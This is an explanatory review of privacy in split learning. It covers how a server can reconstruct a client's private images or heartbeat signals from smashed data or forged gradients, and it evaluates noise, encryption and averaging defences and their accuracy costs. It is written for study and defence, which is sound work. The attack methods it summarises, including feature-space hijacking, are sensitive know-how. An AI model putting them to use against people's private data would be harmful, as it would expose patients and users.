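# Privacy protection in split learning: noise, encryption and data modification, and what each costs in accuracy

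## How split learning works, what it leaks and how protection is measured

Split learning trains one neural network across two parties. A client that holds private data, such as a hospital or a phone, runs the first few layers of the network, and a server with more computing power runs the rest. Otkrist Gupta and Ramesh Raskar described the method in 2018, and researchers have since proposed it for medical records and for devices too weak to train a whole model. The raw data never leave the client, but the client sends the server numbers computed from them, so privacy depends on how much those numbers reveal about the data.

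A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights (the parameters) and passes the result on. Training adjusts the parameters until the final output agrees with known answers, the labels. A loss function measures the disagreement, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction and size of the change each parameter needs. Split learning cuts the chain at one point. The last layer on the client's side is called the cut layer, and its output activations are called smashed data.

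### One training step

Here f denotes the client's layers, g the server's layers, x a batch of inputs and y their labels. In vanilla split learning, the simplest arrangement, a training step runs as follows.

1. The client computes the smashed data z = f(x) and sends z to the server together with y.
2. The server computes the prediction ŷ = g(z) and the loss L(ŷ, y).
3. The server works backwards through g, updates its own parameters and obtains ∂L/∂z, the gradient of the loss with respect to the smashed data. It sends this gradient to the client.
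4. The client uses the chain rule, ∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂z)(∂z/∂θ), to find the gradient for its own parameters θ, and moves them a small step in the opposite direction.

With a single client, the calculations are the same as if one machine held the whole network, so splitting alone does not reduce accuracy. In *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023) split ResNet-20, a standard 20-layer image classifier, at several depths. At the shallowest cut, the client held 9 layers with about 29,000 parameters, and the server held 245,000 parameters. At the deepest cut they considered practical, the client held 15 layers with 125,000 parameters, and the server held 149,000. Cutting one block deeper would give the client more of the model than the server, which would defeat the purpose of splitting it.

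In vanilla split learning, the client sends the labels to the server, and a label such as a diagnosis can be as sensitive as the input. U-shaped split learning avoids this by cutting the network twice. The client keeps the first layers f and the last layers h, and the server runs only the middle layers. Each training step then takes four messages instead of two. The client sends z to the server, the server returns the output of its middle layers, the client finishes the prediction, computes the loss and sends a gradient to the server, and the server sends ∂L/∂z back.

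| | Vanilla | U-shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Client only | Client only |
| Labels | Client and server | Client only |
| Smashed data | Client and server | Client and server |
| Final prediction and loss | Server | Client |
| Gradient at the server's output | Server | Client computes it, server receives it |
| Gradient with respect to smashed data | Server computes it, client receives it | Server computes it, client receives it |

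The server receives the smashed data either way. The U-shaped setup keeps the server from seeing the labels directly, but the gradient that the client sends to the server still depends on them.

### What the server can recover

The harm a server can do depends first on whether it follows the protocol. A semi-honest (or "honest-but-curious") server follows every step correctly but tries to learn what it can from the data it receives. A malicious server departs from the protocol. In feature-space hijacking, for example, it returns false gradients that steer the client's layers towards outputs the server already knows how to decode. These gradients leave traces, so a client that checks for them can stop the training. A semi-honest server sends exactly what an innocent one would, so the client cannot detect it and can protect itself only by changing what it shares. Most of the literature assumes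 a semi-honest server. In *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025) consider this assumption too optimistic, since real attackers may also manipulate gradients or collude.

Smashed data are open to inversion because little forces the client's layers to discard information. *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes for a common case, a ResNet-18 network with inputs from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. The cut layer outputs 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 numbers per picture, while the picture itself, at 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, has only 3,072. The output may still lose some of the picture's information, but its size does not force it to.

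Adding layers to the client's part of the model protects its data somewhat, because later layers keep less of the detail that the task does not need. Zhu and colleagues doubled and halved the number of filters in each layer and found that wider models were easier to attack, because their smashed data have more dimensions.

The server does not know f. It does not have the client's parameters, and it cannot run images of its choice through the client's layers and see the outputs. Passive reconstruction attacks work around this by building a substitute for f, and they differ in what the server must know to build it.

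*UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2021) assumes the least about what the server has. The server knows the architecture of the client's layers but has no data similar to the client's. It starts with a random copy of those layers and a guessed image, then alternately adjusts the image and the copy's parameters until the copy's output matches z, with a penalty that favours smooth images. On small networks this recovered recognisable digits, clothes and photographs, taking one to five minutes per image on a personal computer. It failed on ResNet-20, where Zhu and colleagues could recognise nothing in its output at any depth. Many combinations of copy and image produce the same z, so matching z does not guarantee that the guessed image matches the real one.

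*A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) introduced the Feature-Oriented Reconstruction Attack (FORA). The server does not need to know the client's architecture, but it needs public images from the same general domain as the client's data. During training, the server trains a substitute client until its outputs on the public images are statistically hard to distinguish from the real smashed data. It then trains a decoder to recover the public images from the substitute's outputs, and runs that decoder on what the client sent. The attack on CIFAR-10 used 5,000 images from a different dataset. With only 1,000, the reconstructions still kept their outlines and most of their detail.

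SDAR (Simulator Decoding with Adversarial Regularization), an attack by Zhu and colleagues, uses what the server's own layers g have learned from the private data, which the other two attacks do not. Because g was trained on that data, a simulator of the client that works well with g has to resemble the real client. The server trains such a simulator and a decoder on labelled auxiliary data. Two further networks, called discriminators, push the simulator's outputs to look like real smashed data and the decoded private images to look like real pictures.

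SDAR's reconstruction quality depends mostly on the discriminator on the simulator. On CIFAR-10 at the deepest practical cut, the average squared pixel error was 0.021 with this discriminator and 0.058 without it. In the U-shaped arrangement, SDAR also inferred about 98% of the labels. Cihangiroglu and colleagues call SDAR the current state of the art among passive attacks.

Shabbir and colleagues object that many attack studies assume capabilities a real adversary may lack, such as access to auxiliary data close to the training distribution. Zhu and colleagues answer that client and server must agree on the task and the kind of data before they can choose a network, so the server knows what to collect. Their measurements partly support this. The error of their SDAR attack rose only from 0.021 to 0.030 with an auxiliary set one twentieth the size of the client's, and to 0.026 without knowledge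 of the architecture. The requirement on labels is harder to meet, because SDAR needs auxiliary classes that also occur in the client's data and a server with unrelated pictures cannot run it. This could make the attack harder to use against a hospital training on a rare condition.

All three attacks take place during training. The parties may then use the trained split model for predictions, a phase called inference, in which the client still sends smashed data but no gradients or labels are exchanged. A protection that acts only on gradients therefore does not protect inference. Zhu and colleagues note that inference is, if anything, easier to attack than training, because the client's layers no longer change from one batch to the next. The start of training is also vulnerable. When Erdoğan and colleagues attacked client layers whose parameters were still random, their average error on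 handwritten digits was 0.097, compared with 0.084 after training.

### Families of protection and the promise of differential privacy

Two surveys from 2025 classify the protections differently. Shabbir and colleagues list data perturbation (mostly noise), secure computation, changes to the model or protocol, and detection of misbehaviour separately. Khan and Michalas (2025), in *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, count noise as one kind of data modification, alongside methods that weaken the statistical link between input and activations or round the activations to fewer levels. Both surveys treat cryptography as a separate family. Setting noise apart, as Shabbir and colleagues do, gives three families: noise, cryptography, and other modification of the data or of what the client computes from them.

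The surveys agree that cryptography adds heavy overhead but disagree about its effect on accuracy. Shabbir and colleagues write that encrypted methods maintain accuracy, while Khan and Michalas rate the accuracy loss from homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read, as high. Zhu and colleagues doubt that homomorphic encryption suits split learning at all. Such schemes offer only addition and multiplication, so the non-linear steps of a deep network need approximations that add to the overhead. Only measurements on particular systems can settle the disagreement about accuracy, and the answer may well depend on how many layers the server has to run under encryption.

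Noise has a theory behind it. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the probability of any output. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all datasets X and X′ that differ in at most one entry, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon bounds the ratio between the probabilities of an output with and without one person's record. If an output has a 1% chance of appearing without a patient's record, then with ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding the record can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, so anyone who sees the output learns little about whether the patient took part. With ε = 0.1, the maximum is about 1.1%. With ε = 10, the permitted factor is roughly 22,000, so the chance could rise all the way to 100%. Delta is a small additional probability by which an output may exceed the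 epsilon bound. Smaller values of both mean stronger privacy, and a procedure usually achieves them by adding random noise from a Laplace or Gaussian distribution.

Two experiments with the same epsilon can offer quite different protection, because the guarantee depends on what counts as a record and what counts as the output. If the output is the trained model, the guarantee limits what the finished parameters reveal about any one training example. If the output is the smashed data for a single picture, the "one entry" that may change is the whole picture, and the guarantee requires that any two pictures produce similar smashed data. Zhu and colleagues conclude from this that differential privacy cannot work for the task, since a client whose output hardly depends on its input has nothing useful to send. The argument is strong for small epsilon. A large epsilon allows the client to send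 useful data, but the guarantee then also allows the server to learn a great deal.

### Reading the measurements

Most tests of protection use images, and four measures recur. Each compares the private image with the attacker's reconstruction.

| Measure | What it computes | Better privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | Average squared difference between pixel values | Higher |
| Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) | −10 log₁₀(MSE) for pixels scaled from 0 to 1, in decibels | Lower |
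| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Agreement in luminance, contrast and structure; 1 for identical images | Lower |
| Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) | Distance between the features that a trained network extracts from each image | Higher |

For a single image, PSNR adds no information to MSE because it is the same error expressed in decibels. An MSE of 0.01 is 20 decibels, and SDAR's 0.021 is a little under 17. LPIPS has "similarity" in its full name but measures distance, so it rises as the images become less alike. The same measure can have opposite arrows in the tables of different papers, because *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* uses arrows to show the direction of a more successful attack and *LightSplit* uses them to show the direction of stronger privacy.

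The measures can also disagree. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* compares FORA with PCAT, an older attack that also trains a pseudo-client. At the deepest cut tested on CIFAR-10, PCAT does better on SSIM (0.121 against 0.030) and PSNR, while FORA does better on LPIPS (0.628 against 0.676). When pictures have large black backgrounds, an attacker who returns a black square scores a low error without having recovered anything, so Cihangiroglu and colleagues score only the foreground of handwritten digits and clothing. None of the four measures shows when a face or a scan stops being recognisable, so the papers also print sample reconstructions.

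Accuracy loss is the drop in task performance compared with the same split model trained without the protection. It can be reported in percentage points or as a percentage of the baseline accuracy, and the two are easy to confuse. In one configuration on CIFAR-10, Cihangiroglu and colleagues report a relative loss of 5.0% from a baseline of 87.24%, or 4.4 points. On a task with a baseline of 60%, the same relative loss would be 3 points.

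The choice of baseline can matter as much as the protection. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* includes a test of differentially private noise on gradients, with these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Setting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| No protection | 71.25% |
| Private training, ε = ∞ (no privacy limit) | 69.68% |
| Private training, ε = 100 | 63.05% |
| Private training, ε = 10 | 61.93% |

Accuracy at ε = 10 is 9.3 points lower than the unprotected model's and 7.8 points lower than that of the same procedure with ε set to infinity. A user would lose the full 9.3 points, but the 7.8-point drop comes closer to isolating the effect of the noise. The 1.6-point difference may come from other parts of the private procedure or from variation between runs.

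In the same experiments, moderate noise on the smashed data, with no privacy guarantee, raised accuracy to 74.39%, above the unprotected model. Noise can keep a network from memorising its training examples, so the most likely explanation is that the unprotected model had not been trained well enough to avoid this and had room to improve. Heavier noise lowered accuracy to 70.62%, which is 0.6 points below the unprotected model and 3.8 below the best model in the table. It also matters which images a paper uses to measure accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues tested protections against SDAR, they reported accuracy on the training images, which is a poor guide to how the model would do on new ones.

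A failed attack is limited evidence that a protection works, because it shows only that one attacker, with one method and one set of assumptions, did not succeed. Testing ResNet-20 against UnSplit alone would have suggested that its smashed data was safe, but SDAR reconstructed the same kind of data in visible detail. Attackers can also adapt to a defense. Zhu and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random parts of the client's layers during training, and gave the server's simulator the same dropout. At a rate of 0.8, the client's training accuracy fell from 96% to 40%, while SDAR's error on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of the benchmark, rose only from 0.022 to 0.025.

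A privacy proof covers every attacker who stays within its assumptions, including those using methods not yet invented, but it limits only the kind of leakage it addresses. A limit on what gradients reveal about one training record does not stop a decoder from reconstructing inputs from the smashed data the client sends. In the gradient-noise test above, setting ε = 10 lowered the SSIM of FORA's reconstructions from 0.830 to 0.621, about three quarters of the original score.

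## Laplace noise on activations: the heartbeat classification experiments

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity as a one-dimensional signal. It can reveal a disease and identify the patient, so a hospital that wants a server's help classifying ECGs has reason not to share the raw signal. Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models*, tested whether split learning would protect such signals, found that it did not, then tried adding Laplace noise to the smashed data.

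The experiments used 26,490 heartbeats from the MIT-BIH arrhythmia database, which holds 48 half-hour recordings from 47 patients. Each heartbeat is a series of 128 values scaled to between 0 and 1, and belongs to one of five types (one normal, four abnormal). Half the heartbeats were used for training and half for testing. They were split at random without regard to patient, so the same patient's beats probably occur in both halves, and accuracy on new patients could be lower than reported.

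The client ran two convolutional layers, which slide short filters along the signal. Each layer had 16 filters, so the smashed data had 16 channels, each a filtered version of the heartbeat. In this vanilla arrangement, the split model classified 98.9% of the test heartbeats correctly, the same percentage as the unsplit model.

Some channels were close to copies of the input. Abuadbba and colleagues showed this by plotting channels beside the original heartbeats, then measured the similarity using distance correlation and dynamic time warping. Distance correlation runs from 0 for independent signals to 1 for fully dependent ones. Dynamic time warping stretches two signals in time to align them as closely as possible and adds up the remaining differences, so a value near 0 means nearly the same shape. Over 10,000 heartbeats, the most revealing channel had an average distance correlation of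 0.89 with the raw signal. Giving the client eight convolutional layers instead of two lowered this only to 0.69.

Abuadbba and colleagues then added Laplace noise at epsilon values of 10, 7, 5, 3 and 1. At ε = 1, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 50%. Always guessing one of the common classes would score 23%, so the model had still learned something. They plot the accuracies for the other epsilon values but don't give the numbers. In *Practical Defences Against Model Inversion Attacks for Split Neural Networks*, Titcombe, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2021) put accuracy at roughly 90% for ε = 10, so even the weakest noise lowered accuracy by about nine points.

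The noise cut the distance correlation of the most revealing channels by 63%, and Abuadbba and colleagues judged that ε = 1 could protect every channel. *Split Ways* (2023), which replaces the noise with encryption, reports that neither extra layers nor noise effectively reduced the leakage. This is more negative than the original results, in which strong noise reduced leakage but ruined the classifier. However, Abuadbba and colleagues compared each channel with the heartbeat separately and did not train a decoder on all 16 together. If several channels carry nearly the same waveform, a decoder can average them to remove some of the noise, so it could reconstruct the heartbeat well even if each channel's distance correlation is low.

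### How much noise an epsilon requires

The Laplace mechanism adds an independent random draw to each number the client sends. The draw comes from the Laplace distribution, whose density at t is (1/2b)·exp(−|t|/b). The scale b sets the spread, and the standard deviation is √2 · b. How large b must be depends on the L1 sensitivity Δ, the largest total change in the output when one record changes:

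Δ = max Σᵢ |zᵢ − z′ᵢ|,

where z and z′ are the activations for any two possible heartbeats.

Suppose the server receives the noisy vector s. If the true activations were z, the density of s is proportional to exp(−Σᵢ|sᵢ − zᵢ|/b), and if they were z′, it is proportional to exp(−Σᵢ|sᵢ − z′ᵢ|/b). By the triangle inequality, the ratio of the two is at most exp(Σᵢ|zᵢ − z′ᵢ|/b), and therefore at most exp(Δ/b). Differential privacy with δ = 0 allows a ratio of at most e^ε. The smallest scale that guarantees this satisfies Δ/b = ε, which gives

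b = Δ/ε.

If a cut layer has 64 activations and the client clips each to the range from 0 to 1, two heartbeats can differ by up to 1 in every activation, so Δ = 64. For ε = 1 on the whole vector, the client must add noise of scale 64 to each value. That noise has a standard deviation of about 90, while the activations never exceed 1. Noise of scale 1 on each value gives ε = 1 for any single value, but the server receives all 64, so ε = 64 for the whole vector. The permitted ratio is then about 6 × 10²⁷, which is too large to be a meaningful limit.

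Training makes this worse, because the client sends every record again in each epoch (one pass through the data). By the simplest rule, the epsilons of repeated releases add up. Abuadbba and colleagues trained for 400 epochs, which in the 64-value example would give:

| Noise scale on each value | ε for one value, sent once | ε for all 64 values, sent once | ε for all 64 values, 400 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
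| 1 | 1 | 64 | 25,600 |
| 64 | 0.016 | 1 | 400 |
| 25,600 | 0.00004 | 0.0025 | 1 |

More refined accounting, which accepts a small δ, lowers the 400 in the second row to about 300 for δ = 10⁻⁵. The client also updates its own layers using the raw heartbeat, so one patient's record affects the smashed data that the client later computes for other patients. Even the sum does not include this influence, and noise on activations alone does not limit it. Client-side DP-SGD, which adds noise to the client's gradients, does limit it.

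Abuadbba and colleagues state neither the sensitivity they used nor the total ε over all epochs. Their accuracies fit only a weaker guarantee, with ε applied to each activation separately rather than to the whole vector. *A More Secure Split* (2023) uses a simplified version of their network for encrypted training on the same heartbeats, sending 256 or 512 activations at a time. With 256 values between 0 and 1, ε = 10 for the whole vector would require noise of scale 25.6 on each value, and no classifier could reach 90% accuracy with that much noise. The ε = 1 that halved the accuracy therefore almost certainly gave much weaker privacy than ε = 1 for the whole vector would.

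Pham, Phan and Chilamkurti (2024), in *Enhancing Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Differentially Private Split Learning*, openly account for privacy one value at a time. They clip each output value to the range from 0 to 1, set the sensitivity to 1 and add Gaussian noise to every value. The Gaussian mechanism uses the L2 sensitivity, the largest straight-line distance between two output vectors, which for 64 values is √64 = 8. The client would therefore need eight times as much noise to give the whole vector the stated epsilon, and about 90 times as much for the 8,192 activations that a typical cut layer produces from a small colour picture. The textbook proof of their formula, σ² = 2s² ln(1.25/δ)/ε² with sensitivity s, also covers only ε below 1, while they use it for values from 2 to 10. They trained for up to 100 epochs and do not report the total privacy loss from the repeated releases.

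This arithmetic quantifies the objection by Zhu and colleagues that differential privacy for a whole input leaves the client nothing useful to send. The same arithmetic applies to the text representations that language models exchange, which often have hundreds or thousands of values per word. Almost all attempts to reduce the accuracy loss keep the noise far below what a meaningful epsilon for the whole input would require, so they have to be judged by how well they withstand attacks.

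### Adding noise to a finished model

Adding the noise only after training avoids repeated releases during training. In the main experiment of Titcombe and colleagues, the client trains normally on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and adds Laplace noise to its smashed data when it uses the finished model. The client can do this without the server's agreement. The attacker has a copy of the client's layers and trains a decoder on 5,000 other digits. At a noise scale of 0.1, the decoder recovered the digits almost completely. At 0.5 the broad shapes survived, and at 1.0 nothing recognisable remained.

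Titcombe and colleagues also let the model train with the noise so that it could adapt, and measured these accuracies:

| Laplace scale during training | Accuracy on MNIST |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.19% |
| 0.2 | 98.00% |
| 0.5 | 98.24% |

The noise had almost no effect on accuracy over this range, but the printed figures stop at 0.5, where the attack still recovered the outlines. MNIST is also an unusually easy task, as Titcombe and colleagues point out. They report no epsilon, and without clipping there is no finite epsilon to report, because activations of unlimited size have unlimited sensitivity. A model that trains with noise of a fixed scale can also learn to produce larger activations, which reduces the noise's relative size for both the classifier and the attacker. The client draws fresh noise each time, so if it sends activations for the same picture 100 times, the server can average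 them and reduce the noise to a tenth.

Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2019), in *Shredder*, also leave the trained model unchanged, but they choose the noise to suit it. They train only the noise n, which has one number for each activation. The loss is the usual classification loss minus α Σᵢ|nᵢ|, so training favours noise that is as large as possible while the server's layers still classify correctly. Once the accuracy is acceptable, they fit a Laplace distribution to the learned numbers and record their rank order, meaning which activation received the largest number, the second largest, and so on. They repeat this until they have 20 distributions. For each new input, the client picks one of the 20 at random, draws fresh noise from it and rearranges the draws into the order recorded with it.

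They measured leakage as mutual information, the number of bits that the input and the transmitted data have in common:

| Network | Mutual information before | After | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | 301.84 | 18.9 | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 network | 236.34 | 90.2 | 1.42% |
| AlexNet (1,000 kinds of object) | 12,661.51 | 4,439.0 | 1.95% |
| VGG-16 (faces) | 28,732.21 | 7,268.7 | 1.68% |

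Across six networks, Mireshghallah and colleagues report an average reduction of 74.70% for an average accuracy loss of 1.58%, but the six reductions they list average 72.1%, and 74.70% is the value for VGG-16 alone. Generating the noise takes about 3% of the time needed to send the data. Over Wi-Fi, inference was 1.79 times as fast with the split network as with the raw input sent to the cloud.

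Shredder loses little accuracy, but it protects privacy less than a reader might infer from the percentages. After the noise is added, the data the server receives still shares more than 7,000 bits of mutual information with a face image. Mutual information is also an average over inputs, and Mireshghallah and colleagues acknowledge that it guarantees nothing to an individual user. The differential privacy guarantee requires independent noise with a scale matched to the sensitivity. Shredder's noise meets neither condition, though they describe the method as "commensurate with differential privacy" because it draws from Laplace distributions. Shredder also puts its thousands of draws in the same rank order each time, so the largest always lands on the same activation with nearly the same value, and each of the 20 distributions produces almost the same noise pattern every time. A server that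 learned the 20 patterns could subtract most of the noise. When Pham and colleagues compared the methods on ECG data, Shredder lost more accuracy for the same protection than noise that was present during training. They attribute this to its use of a model that had not adapted to the noise.

*Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (Okada and Nishio, 2026) adapts a finished model to the noise without changing its layers. The method is meant for commercial systems in which the user can alter neither the client's part of the model nor the server's. The client feeds the output z of its frozen layers into a small trainable network S, called an adapter, and sends z + S(z) with added Gaussian noise. During training, the server returns gradients as in ordinary split learning, but only the adapter's 443,000 parameters change. The adapter learns corrections that help the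 server's frozen layers classify correctly despite the noise.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 88% with noise of standard deviation 1.0. Without noise, the frozen model alone scored 89.4% on all ten classes, and an adapter trained for one user's selection of classes reached 93.8%. The noise therefore lowered accuracy by between one and six points, depending on which of these is the right baseline.

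Okada and Nishio state that the adapter does not provide privacy and only repairs the damage done by the noise. Since nothing limits the size of S(z), the adapter may work partly by making the activations larger, which would also help an attacker. They argue that an attacker cannot account for the adapter because it stays on the client's device. However, the FORA attack needs no knowledge of the client's architecture and could in principle imitate the adapter along with the other client layers.

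*Accurate Split Learning on Noisy Signals* instead cleans up the noisy signal by scaling it and masking randomly chosen values. These steps brought accuracy at high noise levels close to the noise-free baseline, and the resulting network resisted a reconstruction attack better than one with plain noise. If the cleaning uses only the noisy values, it cannot weaken a differential privacy guarantee, because nothing computed from those values alone can reveal more about the input than they already do.

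### Where to put the noise

The client can add noise to the raw input, to the smashed data or to anything in between. Pham and colleagues compared these positions on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against a strong attacker that could send chosen images through a client's layers and train a decoder on the results. At the same noise level, noise on the input hid the images best but also reduced accuracy most, because later layers can amplify it. Noise on deeper layers gave a better trade-off. In the MNIST model, for a similar loss of accuracy, noise in the second group of convolutional layers made reconstructions twice as dissimilar to the originals (measured as 1 − SSIM) as noise in the first group did. Noise at the cut layer gave the best balance between accuracy and reconstruction quality, which supports the usual practice of adding it there. The pattern was the same for membership inference, which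 tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training set.

To gain the advantage of the deeper layers, the client has to run them. This advantage does not come from a better epsilon for the whole input, because Pham and colleagues set the sensitivity to 1 at every layer, regardless of how many values the layer has.

Another advantage of adding noise to the input is that an input is often smaller than the activations computed from it. Pham and colleagues tried to keep this advantage while adding the noise at the cut layer. The client adds noise to its smashed data, then runs one extra layer, a transposed convolution, that converts the noisy activations into an array the size of the original input. The server runs a complete network on that array. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, accuracy was the same as with noise at the cut layer, while reconstructions were about as poor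 as with noise on the input.

They calculate that the method also reduces communication on CIFAR-10 by a factor of 5.3, from 32 × 16 × 32 = 16,384 values per picture to 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072. The 16,384 looks like a mistake, because they split the network after a pooling layer, which normally halves both the height and the width of a 32 × 32 picture. That would leave 32 × 16 × 16 = 8,192 values, making the reduction a factor of 2.7.

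### Several clients with one server

Hospitals that train a model together may want different amounts of noise. Pham and colleagues found that a client loses more accuracy when it adds more noise than the others than when all clients add the same amount. They trained a digit classifier with five clients. When all five used ε = 2, each reached about 73% accuracy. When only one did, its accuracy dropped to 66.3%, while the others scored 98.8%, because the server's part of the model was trained mostly on clean data and became worse at handling noisy data. With ten clients on CIFAR-10, seven of them without noise, the client at ε = 2 scored 31.0%, compared with 69.3% when all clients used that setting.

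The remedy adds no work for the clients. When a client sends smashed data with little or no noise, the server copies each batch and adds enough Gaussian noise to the copy to match the noisiest client. The variances of independent Gaussian noise add up, so the server only has to add noise whose variance is the difference between the two clients' variances. It then trains on the original and the copy together. On CIFAR-10 this raised the accuracy of the client at ε = 2 from 31.0% to 63.9%, while clients without noise lost half a percentage point.

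They repeated the test on the heartbeat data of Abuadbba and colleagues, with five clients of whom one added noise. The cut came after the first convolutional layer instead of the second, and the noise was Gaussian instead of Laplace, so the figures do not fill the gaps in the original experiment exactly. They do show how steeply accuracy falls:

| ε (per value) | Noisy client, ordinary training | Noisy client, server adds noisy copies | Other clients, server adds noisy copies |
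|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92.7% | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| 7 | 87.6% | 89.8% | 98.1% |
| 5 | 80.0% | 86.3% | 98.1% |
| 3 | 64.3% | 72.7% | 97.7% |

At ε = 3, the remedy recovers 8.4 points of accuracy for the noisy client, which still trails the others by 25 points. It corrects the disadvantage of being in the minority but doesn't restore the accuracy lost to the noise itself. When the clients held different mixtures of heartbeat types, as real hospitals would, the client with the most noise lost about another 5%.

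*Guarding the Middle* (Zaland, Mistry and Bhuyan, 2026) combines noise with averaging across clients in a method called KD-UFSL. It uses U-shaped split learning with ten clients, and a parameter server merges the clients' copies of the model after each round. Each client adds Gaussian noise to its raw inputs, where Pham and colleagues found that noise damaged accuracy most. The parameter server then sorts the clients into groups of at least k, where k is three in most experiments, and averages the smashed data within each group. The training server, which is the suspected attacker, receives only these averages. The grouping borrows from k-anonymity, an older privacy standard that requires each record to be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others.

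Zaland and colleagues trained a decoder on data similar to the clients' and measured its reconstructions. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing:

| Protection | CIFAR-10 MSE | CIFAR-10 SSIM | Fashion-MNIST MSE | Fashion-MNIST SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.007 | 0.949 | 0.655 | 0.212 |
| Noise only | 0.010 | 0.922 | 0.403 | 0.176 |
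| Averaging only | 0.035 | 0.752 | 0.881 | 0.150 |
| Both | 0.086 | 0.547 | 0.428 | 0.119 |

On CIFAR-10 the combination protected better than either part alone, even though it used half as much noise as the noise-only setting (0.1 against 0.2). Accuracy fell by only about 2 to 2.5 points. On Fashion-MNIST the combination lowered SSIM, which suggests better privacy, but it also lowered MSE, which suggests worse. With ResNet-50 the attack on CIFAR-10 reached an SSIM of only 0.065 without any protection, so there was little room to improve privacy.

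Zaland and colleagues give the formula for differential privacy but do not report an epsilon. A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels with values from 0 to 1 has an L2 sensitivity of √3,072, or about 55, which is more than 500 times a noise level of 0.1. Any epsilon for the whole picture would be far too large to give a meaningful guarantee, so the protection depends on the averaging. Averaging the data of three clients protects them only weakly, because a third of each client's signal remains in the average. The parameter server also has to see each client's smashed data to compute the average, so the method needs a parameter server that the clients trust and that does not collude with the training server.

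It is also unclear what the experiments averaged. In the equations, the training server processes the mean of the group's smashed data, so each client must predict the label of its own picture from a mixture of three. In the pseudocode, a group's clients share one set of server layers, but each client's smashed data pass through those layers separately. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the small loss of accuracy is easier to understand, but the server would still have access to each client's smashed data.

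Moving the cut made a larger difference than either protection. With KD-UFSL, the SSIM on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.547 to 0.035 when the client held one more block of ResNet-18, and rose to 0.762 when the client held one fewer. Part of the privacy gain may come from a weaker attack, because the decoder has to mirror the client's layers and becomes deeper and harder to train as the client holds more of them.

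## Differentially private training against a server that hijacks the client

Differentially private training usually adds noise to a neural network's parameter updates, not to its activations. A client in split learning can do this alone with ready-made software and obtain an epsilon (ε) for its whole training run. *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning* (Gawron and Stubbings, 2022) tests whether this protects the client from a malicious server. At ε = 10, the server still reconstructed the private images, but it needed more training steps.

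### How the server takes over the client's layers

The client updates its layers with the gradients that the server sends, but it cannot see which loss they came from. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, built feature-space hijacking on this weakness. The server abandons the agreed task and trains three networks of its own, using public images x′ of the same general kind as the client's:

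- An encoder E turns an image into a vector of the same size as the smashed data.
- A decoder E⁻¹ turns such a vector back into an image. The server trains the two together until E⁻¹(E(x′)) is close to x′.
- A discriminator D estimates the probability that a vector came from E and not from the client.

The server then sends the client the gradient of log(1 − D(f(x))) instead of the task's gradient. This loss falls as D classifies the client's output as the encoder's, so each update moves the client's layers f towards E's representation. Once the two representations overlap, the server applies E⁻¹ to the smashed data to approximate x.

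The hijacking server trains the client to imitate a network that the server can already invert, whereas in the passive FORA attack the server trains a substitute to imitate the client. Training the client this way probably explains why a deeper cut gave little protection when Pasquini and colleagues tested four depths. It slowed the attack but hardly changed the final error. The server doesn't need labels or knowledge of the client's architecture or task. The attack took about 1,000 training steps on images of digits and clothing, and about 3,000 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The server could also reconstruct digits of a class missing from its public images, although zeros came out worse than the others. A variant trains the client's layers to reveal one attribute instead of the whole picture, and it identified faces as male or female with more than 90% accuracy.

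The U-shaped arrangement does not help, because the server ignores the gradient the client computes from the labels and returns a forged one. The server can also train a separate network on the real task and pass that network's output to the client's final layers, so that the client sees its loss falling as expected.

### Noise on the client's gradients

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and colleagues described in 2016, changes how a network learns from each batch of B records:

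1. Compute the gradient gᵢ for each record separately.
2. Clip it to a maximum length C by replacing gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by B.
4. Update the parameters with the result.

After clipping, one record can change the sum by at most C, and the noise is scaled to hide a change of that size. An accounting method converts σ, the batch size, the number of steps and δ into a single ε for the trained parameters.

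Gawron and Stubbings took the published code for the hijacking attack and replaced the client's optimiser with a differentially private one. The client clips and adds noise after it receives the server's gradients, so the server cannot switch the protection off. These were the results on MNIST:

| Privacy setting | Training steps | Reconstructed digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | Accurate |
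| ε = 100 | 10,000 | Much closer to the originals than at ε = 10 |
| ε = 10 | 10,000 | Poor, with the error still falling |
| ε = 10 | 100,000 | Very low error |
| ε = 0.5 | 100,000 | Much higher error, still falling |

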